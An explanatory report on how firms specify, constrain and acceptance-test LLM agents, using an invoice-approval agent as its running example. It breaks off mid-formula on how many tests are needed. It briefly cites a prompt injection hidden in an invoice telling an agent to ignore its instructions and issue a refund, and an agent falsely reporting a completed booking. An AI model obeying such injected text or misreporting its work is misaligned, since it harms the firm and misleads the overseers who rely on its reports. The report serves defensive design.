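# Specifying and validating the work of AI agents in firms: what it costs and where it pays

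## What do specification, guardrails and acceptance tests mean for an AI agent?

An LLM agent is a computer system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reports that firms already use such agents to process documents, answer customers' questions, search internal records and write software. Before a firm hands over such work, it has to write down what the work is, limit what the agent may do, and test whether its results are good enough. Much of this falls to domain experts, people who know the work itself, such as a nurse, an accountant or a claims handler, and their time is expensive. Whether the effort pays depends on how much work the agent then does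 and how much damage its mistakes cause.

### What makes an agent different

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as working in a loop. The model plans a step towards the goal, acts by calling a tool such as a database search or a payment system, observes the result, and repeats the process until the task is complete or the agent has to stop. Ordinary software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds the results back in.

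A chatbot only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* does not count simple chatbots as agents because their model does not control a workflow, the sequence of steps that leads to the user's goal. An agent's mistakes can directly affect a firm's records and bank account. A tester therefore has to check the outcome of an agent's work as well as the transcript, the record of everything the agent did and wrote. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends a conversation by saying it has booked the flight. That statement is part of the transcript, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, and the agent may report a booking when there is none.

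With conventional software, a programmer decides in advance which step follows which. In *Building effective agents*, Anthropic calls a system a "workflow" if it puts a language model on such a fixed path, and an "agent" if the model directs its own process and choice of tools. The distinction is less clear in practice. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what an agent is, and a firm can give an agent a detailed procedure, the freedom to decide how to do a task, or something in between. Most of the agents that deal with firms' customers in mid-2026 are fairly tightly controlled. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, banks and online marketplaces among others, found that these agents follow a procedure handbook and work within strict limits.

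Because an AI agent chooses its own steps, its results can vary between runs. It can process the same invoice in two different ways and reach two different answers, and small changes in the wording of its instructions can also change the result. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). This calculation applies to a single task. An average of 75% over many tasks could also come from an agent that always gets three quarters of the tasks right and always gets the rest wrong. That pattern is much easier for a firm to manage, because it can find the kind of task that fails and leave it to people. To tell the patterns apart, the firm has to run each test several times.

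Instructions in plain English can be ambiguous, whereas each statement in a programming language has one fixed meaning. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and come away with different ideas of how the agent should handle unusual cases. Plain English lets an accountant write or correct the instructions without a programmer, but no software will reliably warn her when a sentence has two meanings.

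### An agent that checks invoices

Suppose a manufacturer wants an agent to check supplier invoices against contracts and approve payment, work similar to the document processing that Reid and colleagues found in use. An invoice arrives by email as a PDF. The agent extracts the items, quantities and prices, finds the contract, and looks up the delivery record. If everything matches, it approves the payment; otherwise, it puts the invoice in an accountant's queue with a note of what is wrong.

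Part of this work is simple arithmetic, which conventional software has done for decades. Reading the contracts is harder. One supplier's contract has a discount in a footnote, another's has three amendments in separate files, and a third describes the goods in different words from the invoice. OpenAI recommends agents for roughly this sort of work, which involves free-text documents, judgement about exceptions, or rules too tangled to maintain.

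The manufacturer has to supply a task specification, guardrails and acceptance tests. A task specification is a written statement of what the agent must produce, from what inputs, under which rules and exceptions. One line of it might read:

> Approve an invoice only if every unit price is at or below the contract price on the delivery date. If a signed amendment covers that date, use the amended price.

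The part of the sentence after the semicolon shows the value of a domain expert, because a programmer who had never worked in accounts would probably have stopped at "contract price".

A guardrail is a limit on what the agent may do. Instructions, software rules, permissions or human approval can each enforce one. For the invoice agent:

> The payment system blocks any approval by the agent above $10,000 until an accountant signs it off.

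This rule sits in the payment system, outside the model. A firm could instead write "do not approve more than $10,000" into the agent's instructions, but then the limit would hold only as long as the model followed them. Invoices come from outsiders, who can insert text that the model may treat as a command. OpenAI gives the example of a message that tells an agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. A limit in the payment system holds even if the model obeys such a message. OpenAI still advises several layers of guardrails, since a single one is unlikely to be enough. It also suggests that firms rate each tool's risk based on whether it can change data or only read it, whether its actions are reversible, and how much money is at stake. IMDA adds that an agent should have only the tools and data its task requires. The invoice agent, for example, does not need to be able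 to edit contracts or change a supplier's bank details.

Guardrails bound the damage without making the agent any more accurate. An overcharge on a $5,000 invoice passes straight under the $10,000 limit.

Catching that kind of error before launch is the job of an acceptance test, a case with a stated standard of success that an agent must meet before the firm puts it to use. For example:

> The agent receives an invoice for 100 valves at $52 each, delivered on 10 March. The contract price is $52, but a signed amendment lowers it to $48 from 1 March. The agent passes if the payment system has no approval for this invoice and the invoice is in the accountant's queue with a note of the $400 overcharge.

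The pass condition depends on the state of the payment system and the queue, so an agent that only reports stopping the payment would fail. It also meets Anthropic's standard for a good test, that two domain experts working separately would reach the same verdict. An agent that sent every invoice to the accountant would pass this case, so the firm also needs cases where approval is the right answer.

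Some outputs have no single right answer, such as a letter the agent writes to the supplier to explain the dispute. To score such an output, the firm needs a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. For the letter, the criteria could be that it names the amendment, states the amount correctly, and stays polite. A person can apply the rubric, or the firm can use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Anthropic recommends checking LLM judges against human experts, because the judges' scores vary from run to run.

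After launch the firm can add human review, in which a person checks an agent's output before it takes effect. The accountant's signature on large payments is an example. Errors will still get through. The residual failure rate is the share of tasks that go wrong despite all tests, guardrails and reviews, and the loss per failure is the average damage, in money, from one such task. IMDA states that some risk always remains and leaves each organisation to decide whether it can tolerate that risk.

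### Verification and validation

An agent can pass every test and still not meet the user's need. For this reason, engineers have long separated verification, which checks the output against the written specification, from validation, which checks that the result meets that need. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, part of the agency's handbook for engineers, defines verification as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements. It defines validation as showing that the product achieves its purpose in the place where people will use it, under realistic conditions and with typical users.

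Suppose a supplier accidentally sends the same invoice twice. Both copies match the contract prices and the delivery record, so the agent approves both and the firm pays twice. If the specification doesn't mention duplicates, the agent has complied with it, and verification would find no error. An accountant who watched the agent handle a month of real invoices might well notice the problem, and validation consists largely of arranging this kind of review.

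An agent can also fail a test while meeting the user's need. Anthropic reports that in a flight-booking test, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the test as written, but Anthropic considered its solution better for the customer. The airline might have disagreed, because the agent was looking for gaps in the airline's rules. A firm therefore has to decide whose need counts before it can judge an agent by "the user's real need".

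Engineers verify a spacecraft design once, according to NASA's *Product Verification*, and then run a smaller set of acceptance tests on every unit built, to catch faults in workmanship. This practice needs some adapting for AI agents, because copies of an agent have no such faults. But a new model from the supplier, a reworded instruction or an extra tool can each alter the agent's behaviour, so the firm has to rerun its tests after any of these changes.

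### Who has to do the validating

Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, make the most direct argument that this work belongs to the firm and cannot come ready-made with the model. Both work at Monitaur, which sells software for governing AI, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. They describe a language model as a foundation, built from general data for general use, and an agent as an application that does a particular job inside a particular firm. A model's maker can report how well the model does on general tests, but an agent's success depends on validation by the people who use it and the people it is meant to benefit.

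Benthall and Clark doubt, for several reasons, that a model's general performance, however good, could replace this validation. The model's training data does not include the firm's private circumstances. The people who build the application know only part of what the firm needs, and they do not control the model, which its maker may update at any time. The firm's managers need reason to trust this agent on this task, which a model maker's general assurances cannot provide. They also note that errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time gets a whole four-step task right about 66% of the time.

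These reasons are not equally strong. The 66% figure assumes that errors are independent and that no later step catches them, but an agent that observes its results can sometimes correct itself. The invoice agent can partly make up for the gap in its training data by reading the contracts when it needs them, but it cannot look up unwritten agreements, such as an understanding with one supplier that small overdeliveries are fine. The paper reports no experiment, and the evidence it cites for the weakness of language models is from 2025 or earlier and is now outdated. The main argument does not depend on that evidence. A far more capable model would misread fewer contracts, but it would still not know that the overdeliveries are acceptable until somebody at the firm told it.

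In their design procedure, the designer first describes everyone with a stake in the process and what each of them wants, then turns the firm's aims into measurable goals, and then imagines what would go wrong if the agent pursued those goals very effectively. All of this happens before anyone builds the agent and validates it in place with the people concerned. For the invoice agent, the designer might foresee that once suppliers notice that bills under $10,000 go through without a human signature, a dishonest one has a reason to split a large bill into small ones. The firm may therefore want a guardrail on the total for each supplier.

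Benthall and Clark find it ironic that firms become interested in agents because of what large language models can do, yet may no longer need those models once they have good validation. A firm that has expressed its goals as tests can try any alternative against them, such as a smaller language model, a set of explicit rules or an older statistical method. If a simpler option passes, the firm gets a system that is cheaper to run and easier to inspect. Benthall and Clark expect such components to make up most of the agents that last.

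That expectation is a forecast, but companies that sell large models give advice consistent with it. OpenAI suggests building a first version with the most capable model, using tests to record how well it does, and then trying smaller models to see whether results stay acceptable. It also acknowledges that fixed rules may be enough for some work. Anthropic recommends the simplest solution that works, which may mean building no agent at all. For the invoices, a plausible end point is a language model that reads the documents and a few lines of ordinary code that compare the prices. The risk is that a simpler system may fail on an unusual contract that the tests don't cover but a large model might have handled, so a firm that makes the swap relies more heavily on its tests.

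The swap also affects only one of the two types of cost. The cost of specifying, testing and maintaining the agent is fixed regardless of how many invoices it handles, while the cost per task, which includes running the model and any human review, recurs with every invoice. The break-even volume is the number of tasks a year at which the agent's savings equal its fixed cost.

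## How do experts write specifications and guardrails?

Experts usually do better to start from real cases and write the rules afterwards, because they may leave out rules they no longer notice they follow. An accountant who has used amended contract prices for ten years may forget to specify that the invoice agent must use them too, even though the rule looks obvious on paper.

### From cases to rules

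The manufacturer already has an archive of paid and disputed invoices. Most invoices in a random sample would match their contracts, so the accountant should also pick out disputes, credit notes and late corrections, where most of the exceptions turn up. The archive shows what she decided but seldom why. Some of her decisions were wrong, such as approving a duplicate payment that nobody caught, so she has to check them before anyone treats them as a standard.

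Other work leaves no such archive. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on their teaching. The team wanted to record real sessions between instructors and the university's teaching consultants, but gave up because recording required consent and might have made the instructors less open. It then staged four conversations, but the transcripts took too much work to clean. Finally, it built a simulated instructor, and 18 paid experts typed advice to it in their own time. This produced over 130 conversations, but the team relied on an LLM judge to check that the simulated instructor's questions resembled real ones.

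Once the cases have been collected, somebody has to find out how the expert decides them. Asking her to describe the job from memory works badly. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, an article on medical training, reports that experts who explain a procedure to novices typically leave out about 70% of the decisions it requires. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a study of surgeons who teach an emergency airway operation, attributes such omissions to knowledge that has become automatic. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), giving the example that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to explain how. An accountant may likewise sense that an invoice is wrong before she can explain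 that the supplier never bills in round numbers.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for drawing out such knowledge. *Gastroscopy for dyspepsia* studied how doctors handle patients with indigestion, using a version that focuses on a recent, routine case. An interviewer using this version with an accountant might ask what she looked at first on an invoice, what she expected to find, and what would have made her refuse payment. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* adds prompts for every step of a procedure, including what good and bad performance look like and which errors the expert has made or seen. Surgeons who follow it typically interview more than 15 experts over three to six months, which few firms would accept for an invoice agent.

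These interviews recover only part of what experts leave out. According to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis*, surgical experts described 22% more steps on average when they taught with such prompts. Steps and decisions are different measures, but a gain of that size would hardly close a 70% gap. Accounts work leaves more written records than surgery, so an accountant may omit less than a surgeon. But she may also hold back because she worries about giving her expertise away, as some experts in the chatbot project did.

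The accountant can then turn the explained cases into rules. It helps to write down each exception with its reason and the cases behind it:

> Pay only for the quantity ordered, except with the castings supplier. It ships whole batches, so accept up to 2% more from it at the contract price (cases 14 and 31). If the excess is larger, send the invoice to the accountant.

The reason tells a later reader when the exception has lost its purpose, for example because the supplier has begun to split batches.

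Two experts can agree on the wording of a rule and still mean different things by it. Shankar and colleagues, in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), watched nine practitioners write criteria for a language model that picked well-known names out of tweets. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to ignore names that appeared as hashtags, such as #Nike, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same automatic check, which looked for the # character and suited only the second practitioner.

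A firm can uncover such differences by having two accountants decide the same batch of cases separately and then discuss the ones they disagree on. Often one of them knew something the other didn't, or the wording was loose. Sometimes they disagree about policy, such as whether to pay a long-standing supplier before a promised credit note arrives. More discussion won't settle that, so the finance director has to choose. The chatbot team held three 90-minute workshops with two paid experts because it doubted that experts would find the time to write criteria on their own. The developers brought a draft based on general advice from the internet, and the experts made it more specific.

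The specification also has to state which cases the agent must hand back to a person. For invoices, these might include any bill without a matching contract, any request to change bank details, and any case in which two rules conflict. For each type of case, the specification must name who receives it and list what the agent has to send along, since an accountant who receives an invoice without an explanation has to start the check again. It must also set a default, such as leaving the invoice unpaid until somebody answers. Handing work back is one way to deal with tacit knowledge, because an accountant who checks every new supplier herself doesn't have to write down how she can tell whether one is genuine.

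### Why the criteria change

Experts revise even a careful draft once they see what the agent produces. While grading outputs, five of the nine practitioners in *Who Validates the Validators?* wanted to add criteria for kinds of mistakes they had not anticipated, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every name in an output to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require it only of most names. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover many of those criteria while grading, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift".

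The study was small and used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now long out of date, but the reason the criteria drifted does not depend on that model. Shankar and colleagues doubted that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people adapt them to the outputs they see, and a new model or a reworded instruction produces new outputs.

Some of this drift improves the specification, as when an accountant sees a duplicate invoice slip through and adds a rule. Relaxing a rule from "every" to "most" is riskier. That may be sensible for tweets, but an accountant who did it for contract prices would be lowering the firm's standard to fit the agent. Before relaxing a rule, the firm should therefore ask for a reason other than the agent's trouble following it.

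People are also inconsistent when nothing has changed. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The ratings agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect. Between the two rounds, the team tuned an AI system to choose ideas that matched the first ratings, and the apparent improvement vanished once they corrected for changes in the raters' standards. The average rating rose by only 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, so "drift" may be too strong a word. The importance that the researchers gave to originality, clarity and other qualities stayed stable. Research ideas are harder to judge than invoices, but an accountant's ratings from one afternoon are still an unreliable standard for the letters that the agent writes to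 suppliers.

If people discover their criteria by working with outputs, a firm could collect them from that work. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, tried this with 30 people and 600 tasks. Half worked with an agent on research paper abstracts and half on charts. They edited the agent's files, changed its plans and sent it comments. A language model turned these corrections into a rubric that the participant could amend.

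The researchers then used the rubrics to score the agent's first attempts, which the participants had gone on to correct. Rubrics written by a language model from the task instructions alone still gave these attempts 98.3% for abstracts and 88.7% for charts, while the interaction rubrics gave them 82.3% and 66.4%. The paper's abstract describes the differences, 16.0 and 22.3 points, as a gain over rubrics "from LMs or humans alone", but they apply only to the model-written rubrics. Human-written rubrics did about as well as the interaction rubrics on abstracts, where the writers were PhD students. On charts, the interaction rubrics caught 17.9% more failures than the human-written ones.

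The comparison is also biased towards interaction, because each person wrote one general rubric by hand for all 20 of their tasks, whereas the interaction rubrics were specific to each task and came partly from corrections to the same attempts that the researchers then scored. The study gives good reason to distrust a rubric that nobody has tried on real outputs, but it is weaker evidence that interaction produces better rubrics than a motivated expert writing by hand. About 70% of the criteria from one user also appeared in most other users' rubrics for the same task, and the rest were personal, such as a liking for numbered lists. A firm that collects criteria from one accountant's corrections will collect her habits too, so a colleague should review the criteria.

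Reviewing drafts can take experts less effort than writing model answers. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), experts only criticised a language model's drafts and a model rewrote them. This produced significantly better test material than the strongest model-written drafts. But reviewing can be tedious. In the chatbot project, experts had to read whole conversations, decide which criteria applied and justify each rating, and the team soon gave most of this work to its developers.

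### Why no specification is complete

Lawyers and economists face a similar problem with contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from an ideal contract that would fix the reward for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts fall short of this. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties presumably don't intend delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

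Most of the reasons they give apply to the invoice agent. Nobody thinks of every situation, which is how the duplicate invoice got through. Some situations are too rare to be worth writing a rule for, such as a supplier that bills in a foreign currency once in three years. Others are impossible to verify. "Pay only for usable goods" is a sensible rule, but the delivery record shows only that the goods arrived. People also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call planned renegotiation.

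Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build AI that could draw on the same background. They were writing about systems that learn from a numerical reward, and language models have since partly met that goal. A current model has been trained on enough text about commerce to recognize, without being told, that rotten peas are unacceptable, but a firm still has to supply its own customs.

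Gaps are also hard to spot in a finished document. *SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether agents can find the flaws in 58 real design proposals from seven open-source software projects, including Linux and Python. Experts had already reviewed each proposal in public, with an average of 94 comments from 15 reviewers. The researchers turned the flaws and remedies from these discussions into 1,726 criteria. Each agent received the original proposal and the project's code and earlier proposals, and had to identify flaws and suggest changes. An agent that matched everything the reviewers had settled on would score 1. The best of 23 agents, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 0.447, and 35.6% of the criteria were not met by any agent.

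One of the proposals, for the cluster software Kubernetes, had such a flaw, one that clear wording alone would not prevent. The proposal was meant to let a group of programs start only when there was room for all of them. But Kubernetes would still reserve machines for one program at a time, so two groups could each take half of the machines and wait for the rest, and neither would start.

Omissions made up 58% of the flaws in *SLR-Eval*. Agents met only 22.8% of the criteria for omissions on average, less than for ambiguities, contradictions or ineffective designs. On questions of scope, rationale and high-level design, they met only 11.1%. When agents found a flaw, they met only 47% of the criteria for its remedy.

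The best agent's score of 0.447 comes from comparing one agent, working alone, with the pooled judgement of many reviewers. Agents also earned nothing for valid objections that no reviewer had raised. A single human reviewer would probably score well below 1 too, so the score does not mean that the best agent is less than half as good as an expert. The pattern of errors is more useful to a firm than the total score. An agent can help to find ambiguous sentences, but an accountant should not count on it to notice that the rule on duplicates is missing.

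### When the customer knows but the specification doesn't

Facts can also get lost between the person who knows them and the written specification. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this at Oracle, the database company. A forward-deployed engineer works inside a customer's organisation, finds out what it needs, and builds it. The researchers started from a real four-month project in which one such engineer delivered a text-to-SQL system, which turns plain-English questions into database queries. From the project's records they listed 17 requirements and six questions the customer had left open.

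A language model then played the customer. Its opening request left out 14, 16 or all 17 of the requirements, depending on the version, and it answered the agent's questions from the list. The agent could ask up to 15 rounds of questions before it submitted its own list.

The strongest of the 15 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, recovered over 80% of the withheld requirements. Models that anyone can download recovered between 40% and 50%, and the figure across all runs was 60%. The weaker models asked few questions. A more detailed opening request did not reliably help. Of the 14 requirements that every opening request left out, the Claude models recovered 71.4% after the vaguest request and 53.6% after the most detailed one, perhaps because agents stop asking sooner when they are given more detail.

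The agents also left 21% of the facts that the customer disclosed in conversation out of their final lists. A run that recovered most of the requirements could still miss an important one. For example, one run with Grok 4.7 recovered 82% of them but left out the limits on response time. An LLM judge produced these figures, and it agreed with a human check on only 36 of 51 decisions about whether a requirement had been recovered, so small differences between models mean little.

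In the second part of the study, agents used the lists to build the system. It had to get at least 60% of a standard set of questions right, produce no more than ten invalid queries on 100 of the customer's real questions, and answer at least 90% of those questions within 15 seconds. Two of eight runs met all three criteria. The human engineer's system also met them and was more accurate than any of the agents' systems. Four runs, including one that had done very well on the standard questions, produced too many invalid queries on the customer's questions.

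Eight runs on one project give only a rough success rate, and poor requirements were not the only cause of failure. Missing login details, for example, stopped two of the six runs with GPT-6.1 Sol. Liu and colleagues recommend that a person review the requirements during discovery and the plan while the agent carries it out. The reviewer would only need to compare the requirements list with the conversation to catch the 21% of facts that went missing after the customer disclosed them.

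In one conversation, the agent asked the customer whether the queries had to be read-only, meaning unable to change any data. The customer had not decided, so the agent recorded the question as open instead of assuming permission. It also recorded that nobody had defined when the clock for the 15-second limit should start and stop. One of the systems built from this list took 16.2 seconds under a provisional definition and failed. Because the list marked the definition as undecided, the customer could see that a different definition might change the result. The invoice specification should have a similar list of open questions, each with a provisional answer for the agent to use.

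### What each kind of guardrail can guarantee

The specification won't cover every situation, so the firm also needs limits that hold in the ones it misses. The four kinds of guardrail differ in how strict those limits are and in the work they require.

| Guardrail | Example for the invoice agent | What it guarantees | What it takes to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Query any invoice that looks unusual." | Nothing, though a good model usually complies | A few sentences from the accountant |
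| Coded rule | Pause if recent payments to one supplier exceed a limit | The check runs whenever the agent uses the payment tool | A condition that software can test, and a programmer |
| Restricted permission | No access to change bank details | The agent's account cannot make the change, whatever the model writes | An administrator, and a system with detailed enough access settings |
| Approval step | The accountant signs payments above $10,000 | No such payment leaves without a person's consent | A threshold, a named approver, and her time for every case |

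Instructions are a weaker guardrail than permissions or approval steps, but they can cover conditions such as "looks unusual" that no programmer could define. Permissions are the most reliable of the three but also the least precise. An agent without access to bank details can't divert a payment by changing them, but if it is allowed to pay, it can still pay the wrong invoice. An approval step depends on the approver's attention, and an accountant who has to sign 200 payments a day may stop reading them.

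Coded rules can be more selective. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing them. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), a check (the conditions that must hold) and an enforcement (what happens if they do). The software can ask a person to inspect the action, have the model re-examine its plan, carry out a predefined action, or stop the agent. Re-examination offers no firmer guarantee than an instruction, because it also relies on the model's judgement. In one of the paper's examples, the user must confirm any transfer to someone outside their family.

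The same form can deal with the dishonest supplier who splits a large bill to stay below the $10,000 limit:

```
rule @inspect_split_bills
trigger
    ApprovePayment
check
    supplier_total_over(10000, 30)
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Just before the agent approves a payment, the software adds the invoice to everything the agent has approved for that supplier in the past 30 days. Suppose the agent approved $6,000 on 3 March and is about to approve another $5,500 on 12 March. The total would be $11,500, so the software pauses the payment and asks the accountant.

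The rule is eight lines long, but most of the work is in defining its condition. A programmer has to write the function that calculates the total, and the accountant has to tell him what to count, including whether two companies with the same bank account are one supplier. An honest supplier that bills $9,000 every week would trigger the rule on nearly every invoice, so the accountant may want a separate limit for each supplier, based on its normal billing. If the firm also wants to pause payments to new bank accounts, it needs another rule, because AgentSpec acts only when all the conditions in a rule are true.

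Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested such rules on agents that write code, control a robot or drive a car. The rules prevented over 90% of the unsafe code runs and all of the robot's hazardous actions, and each check took milliseconds. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Some rules for the code agent also stopped programs that the researchers later judged harmless, including all 24 that the rules flagged in one category. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the dangers in the test, so the results show how well the rules work against dangers that people have foreseen. A language model can also draft rules, but a person still has to decide which dangers matter.

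An AgentSpec rule also runs in the software around the agent, so it checks only actions that pass through that software. If the agent could reach the payment system by another route, such as a web browser, the rule would not run. The firm therefore still needs to restrict the agent's permissions so that no such route exists.

### How much to settle in advance

Software developers disagree about how much to specify before the agent starts. Some consider detailed specifications a relic of the days when writing code was expensive, and would rather give the agent a rough goal and correct what it produces. An essay published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, argues that this takes more effort than it seems to, because somebody has to review each attempt, explain what was wrong and check again. That person's judgment in effect serves as the specification. A written test takes effort once and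 then checks the same condition every time.

The essay argues that total cost is lowest at a level of detail between specifying nothing and specifying everything, and that this level depends on the work. A small, contained task needs a goal, a few examples and clear acceptance criteria. More detail is justified for predictable work, such as data transfer, and for chains of agents, where one agent treats another's misunderstanding as fact. For exploratory work, the essay suggests fixing only the boundaries, such as what must not happen and which decisions need a person. Too much text can also do harm, because an agent may follow outdated notes alongside the current rules. The essay supports its claim about total cost with experience and argument rather than measurements.

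The evidence on changing criteria favours correcting later, since some requirements don't exist until people see outputs. The customer in the Oracle project could not have answered the six open questions at the start, however long the engineer had waited. But late correction can be slow. *SLR-Eval* cites a study of failures in distributed computer systems in which design flaws took an average of 205 days to resolve, compared with 81 for coding errors, although the flaws that take longest to fix may also be the hardest to foresee.

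Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat the choice as weighing the risk of releasing a system now against the value of what the designer would learn by waiting. For the invoice agent, the answer depends on the action. If the accountant reads each letter before it goes out, a poor draft takes her a few minutes to fix, and she can develop the rules for letters as she corrects them. A payment may be impossible to recover, so she should write the rules on prices, duplicates and bank details before launch.

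The firm can also limit the agent to recommending payments for the first month. Its mistakes then take up the accountant's time instead of losing the firm money, and she can revise her criteria before the agent acts on them. During that month, however, she has to check the agent's work as well as do her old job.

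## How are acceptance tests built, and how many are needed?

While the agent only recommends payments, the accountant's decision on each invoice can also serve as the right answer for an acceptance test. To build the test, the firm saves the invoice, contract and delivery record as they stood on the day she decided, and specifies what the payment system and her queue should contain afterwards. The firm also needs a way to score the agent's result and enough cases for the total score to be meaningful.

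### Programs, judges and experts

A program can score anything the firm can state as a condition on data. It can therefore check most of the invoice agent's work, including whether a payment exists, how much it was for, and which account it went to. Such programs are fast and cheap and score the same result the same way every time, but Anthropic warns that they reject valid results their author did not foresee. For example, a program that searches a letter for "$400" would fail one that gives the overcharge as "400 dollars".

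An LLM judge handles that kind of variation better, so it suits outputs with many acceptable versions, such as the letters to suppliers. How well it judges depends largely on its rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes a single overall mark, separate marks for several qualities, and yes-or-no statements. A statement such as "The letter names the amendment" will produce more consistent verdicts than a mark out of 10 for clarity. A rubric can also score the agent's steps, which catches right answers reached by faulty reasoning. If the agent holds back an overpriced invoice only because it misread the delivery date, a check of the queue will pass the agent's work, but the agent may well pay the next overpriced invoice.

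An expert is the slowest and most expensive scorer. The firm needs her to score cases that nobody has written criteria for yet, and to check the programs and the judge.

Judges can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines how office tasks are scored at Scale AI, which sells tests and training data to AI developers. The judge gave three identical copies of one output 0, 0.125 and 0.175 out of 1. It gave a financial memo known to be perfect only 0.5 because the software that prepared the file had dropped the charts. Yet it passed the memo on the criteria about those charts, while stating that it could not verify their data. After a second model described the charts, the judge gave the perfect memo 0.98 and caught an error in another memo, whose chart showed a loss as a gain.

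Shi and colleagues recommend starting with a rubric written by people, turning every item that a program can score accurately into code, and leaving the rest to a judge. For the supplier letter, a program would compare the amount with the payment record, a judge would assess the explanation, and the accountant would read a sample.

### From an expert's rubric to checking code

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe this conversion in detail in *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*. At Baidu, the Chinese technology company, they built a test of 100 office tasks, such as calculating a payroll or reformatting a paper, which take a person 2.32 hours on average. Office workers proposed 1,715 tasks, and experts kept those with a real need and a clear deliverable. They also removed requirements too subjective to score reliably, so the method is easier to apply here than in a firm that can't choose its work.

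For each task, a language model drafts a rubric, and experts revise it by deleting vague items, adding missing requirements and adjusting the weights. The finished rubric has two parts. The usability part checks that the file has the right format, opens and can be edited. A file that fails any of these checks scores zero. The completion part awards 1, 3 or 5 points for each requirement met, depending on how long and difficult the work would be for a person. It deducts 1, 3 or 5 points for damage, such as a disrupted layout, depending on how hard the damage is to repair. If a task offers 30 points and an agent earns 21 but loses 3 for a disrupted layout, its score is 18/30, or 60%.

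A coding agent then turns the rubric into a checking program and looks for mismatches between the two. Experts inspect the program's logic item by item, and the agent revises the program afterward. If a program can't score an item reliably, the experts restate the item as something observable. For example, "looks professional" might become "all headings have the same font and size".

Next comes calibration. Experts score a set of agent-made files by hand, the program scores the same files, and the team compares the results for each item. Comparing only the totals would hide errors that cancel out. Zhou and colleagues trace each disagreement to one of four causes, and each has its own remedy:

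- If the program has a bug, they correct the code.
- If the rubric is ambiguous, they rewrite the item.
- If the experts interpret an item differently, they agree on a common standard.
- If the agent found another valid way to do the task, they extend the program to accept it.

They repeated this until the program and the experts agreed closely enough. This produced 219 usability checks and 2,009 completion checks, or about 22 for each task.

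Zhou and colleagues don't report how closely the two agreed in the end. That figure matters because the human workers' files scored low even though experts had checked them and returned unsatisfactory ones for revision. The best human file for each task averaged only 27.79 out of 100, and 29% of these files scored zero. The best of five Chinese models, GLM-5.2, averaged 17.91. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low human scores to long tasks and to the penalties for damage, and they acknowledge that the experts could not check every detail. But the programs may also be stricter than the people who would use the files.

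A firm can check its acceptance tests by scoring work it already knows to be good. Anthropic recommends that every test have a reference solution, a known output that passes all the checks. It also says that a test is usually broken if a leading model fails it on every one of many attempts.

Acceptance tests should also fail work that is known to be bad. In a study by Shi and colleagues, all 603 checking programs written by models gave full marks to the reference answers. The researchers then corrupted the most important number in the document for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted version. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because the wrong number was one item among many.

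The same could happen to the supplier letter. If the amount is worth 3 of the rubric's 20 points, a letter with the wrong amount can still score 85%. Shi and colleagues therefore make key facts a pass-or-fail condition for the whole document and use weighted points only for the rest. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* has such conditions for usability but not for key figures, so an accountant who copied its design would need to add one for the amount.

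### How many tests a failure rate requires

Suppose the agent fails each task with probability p, and the tests are independent random draws from its work. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The firm wants enough tests that an agent with a failure rate of p or worse would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

> (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

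> n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

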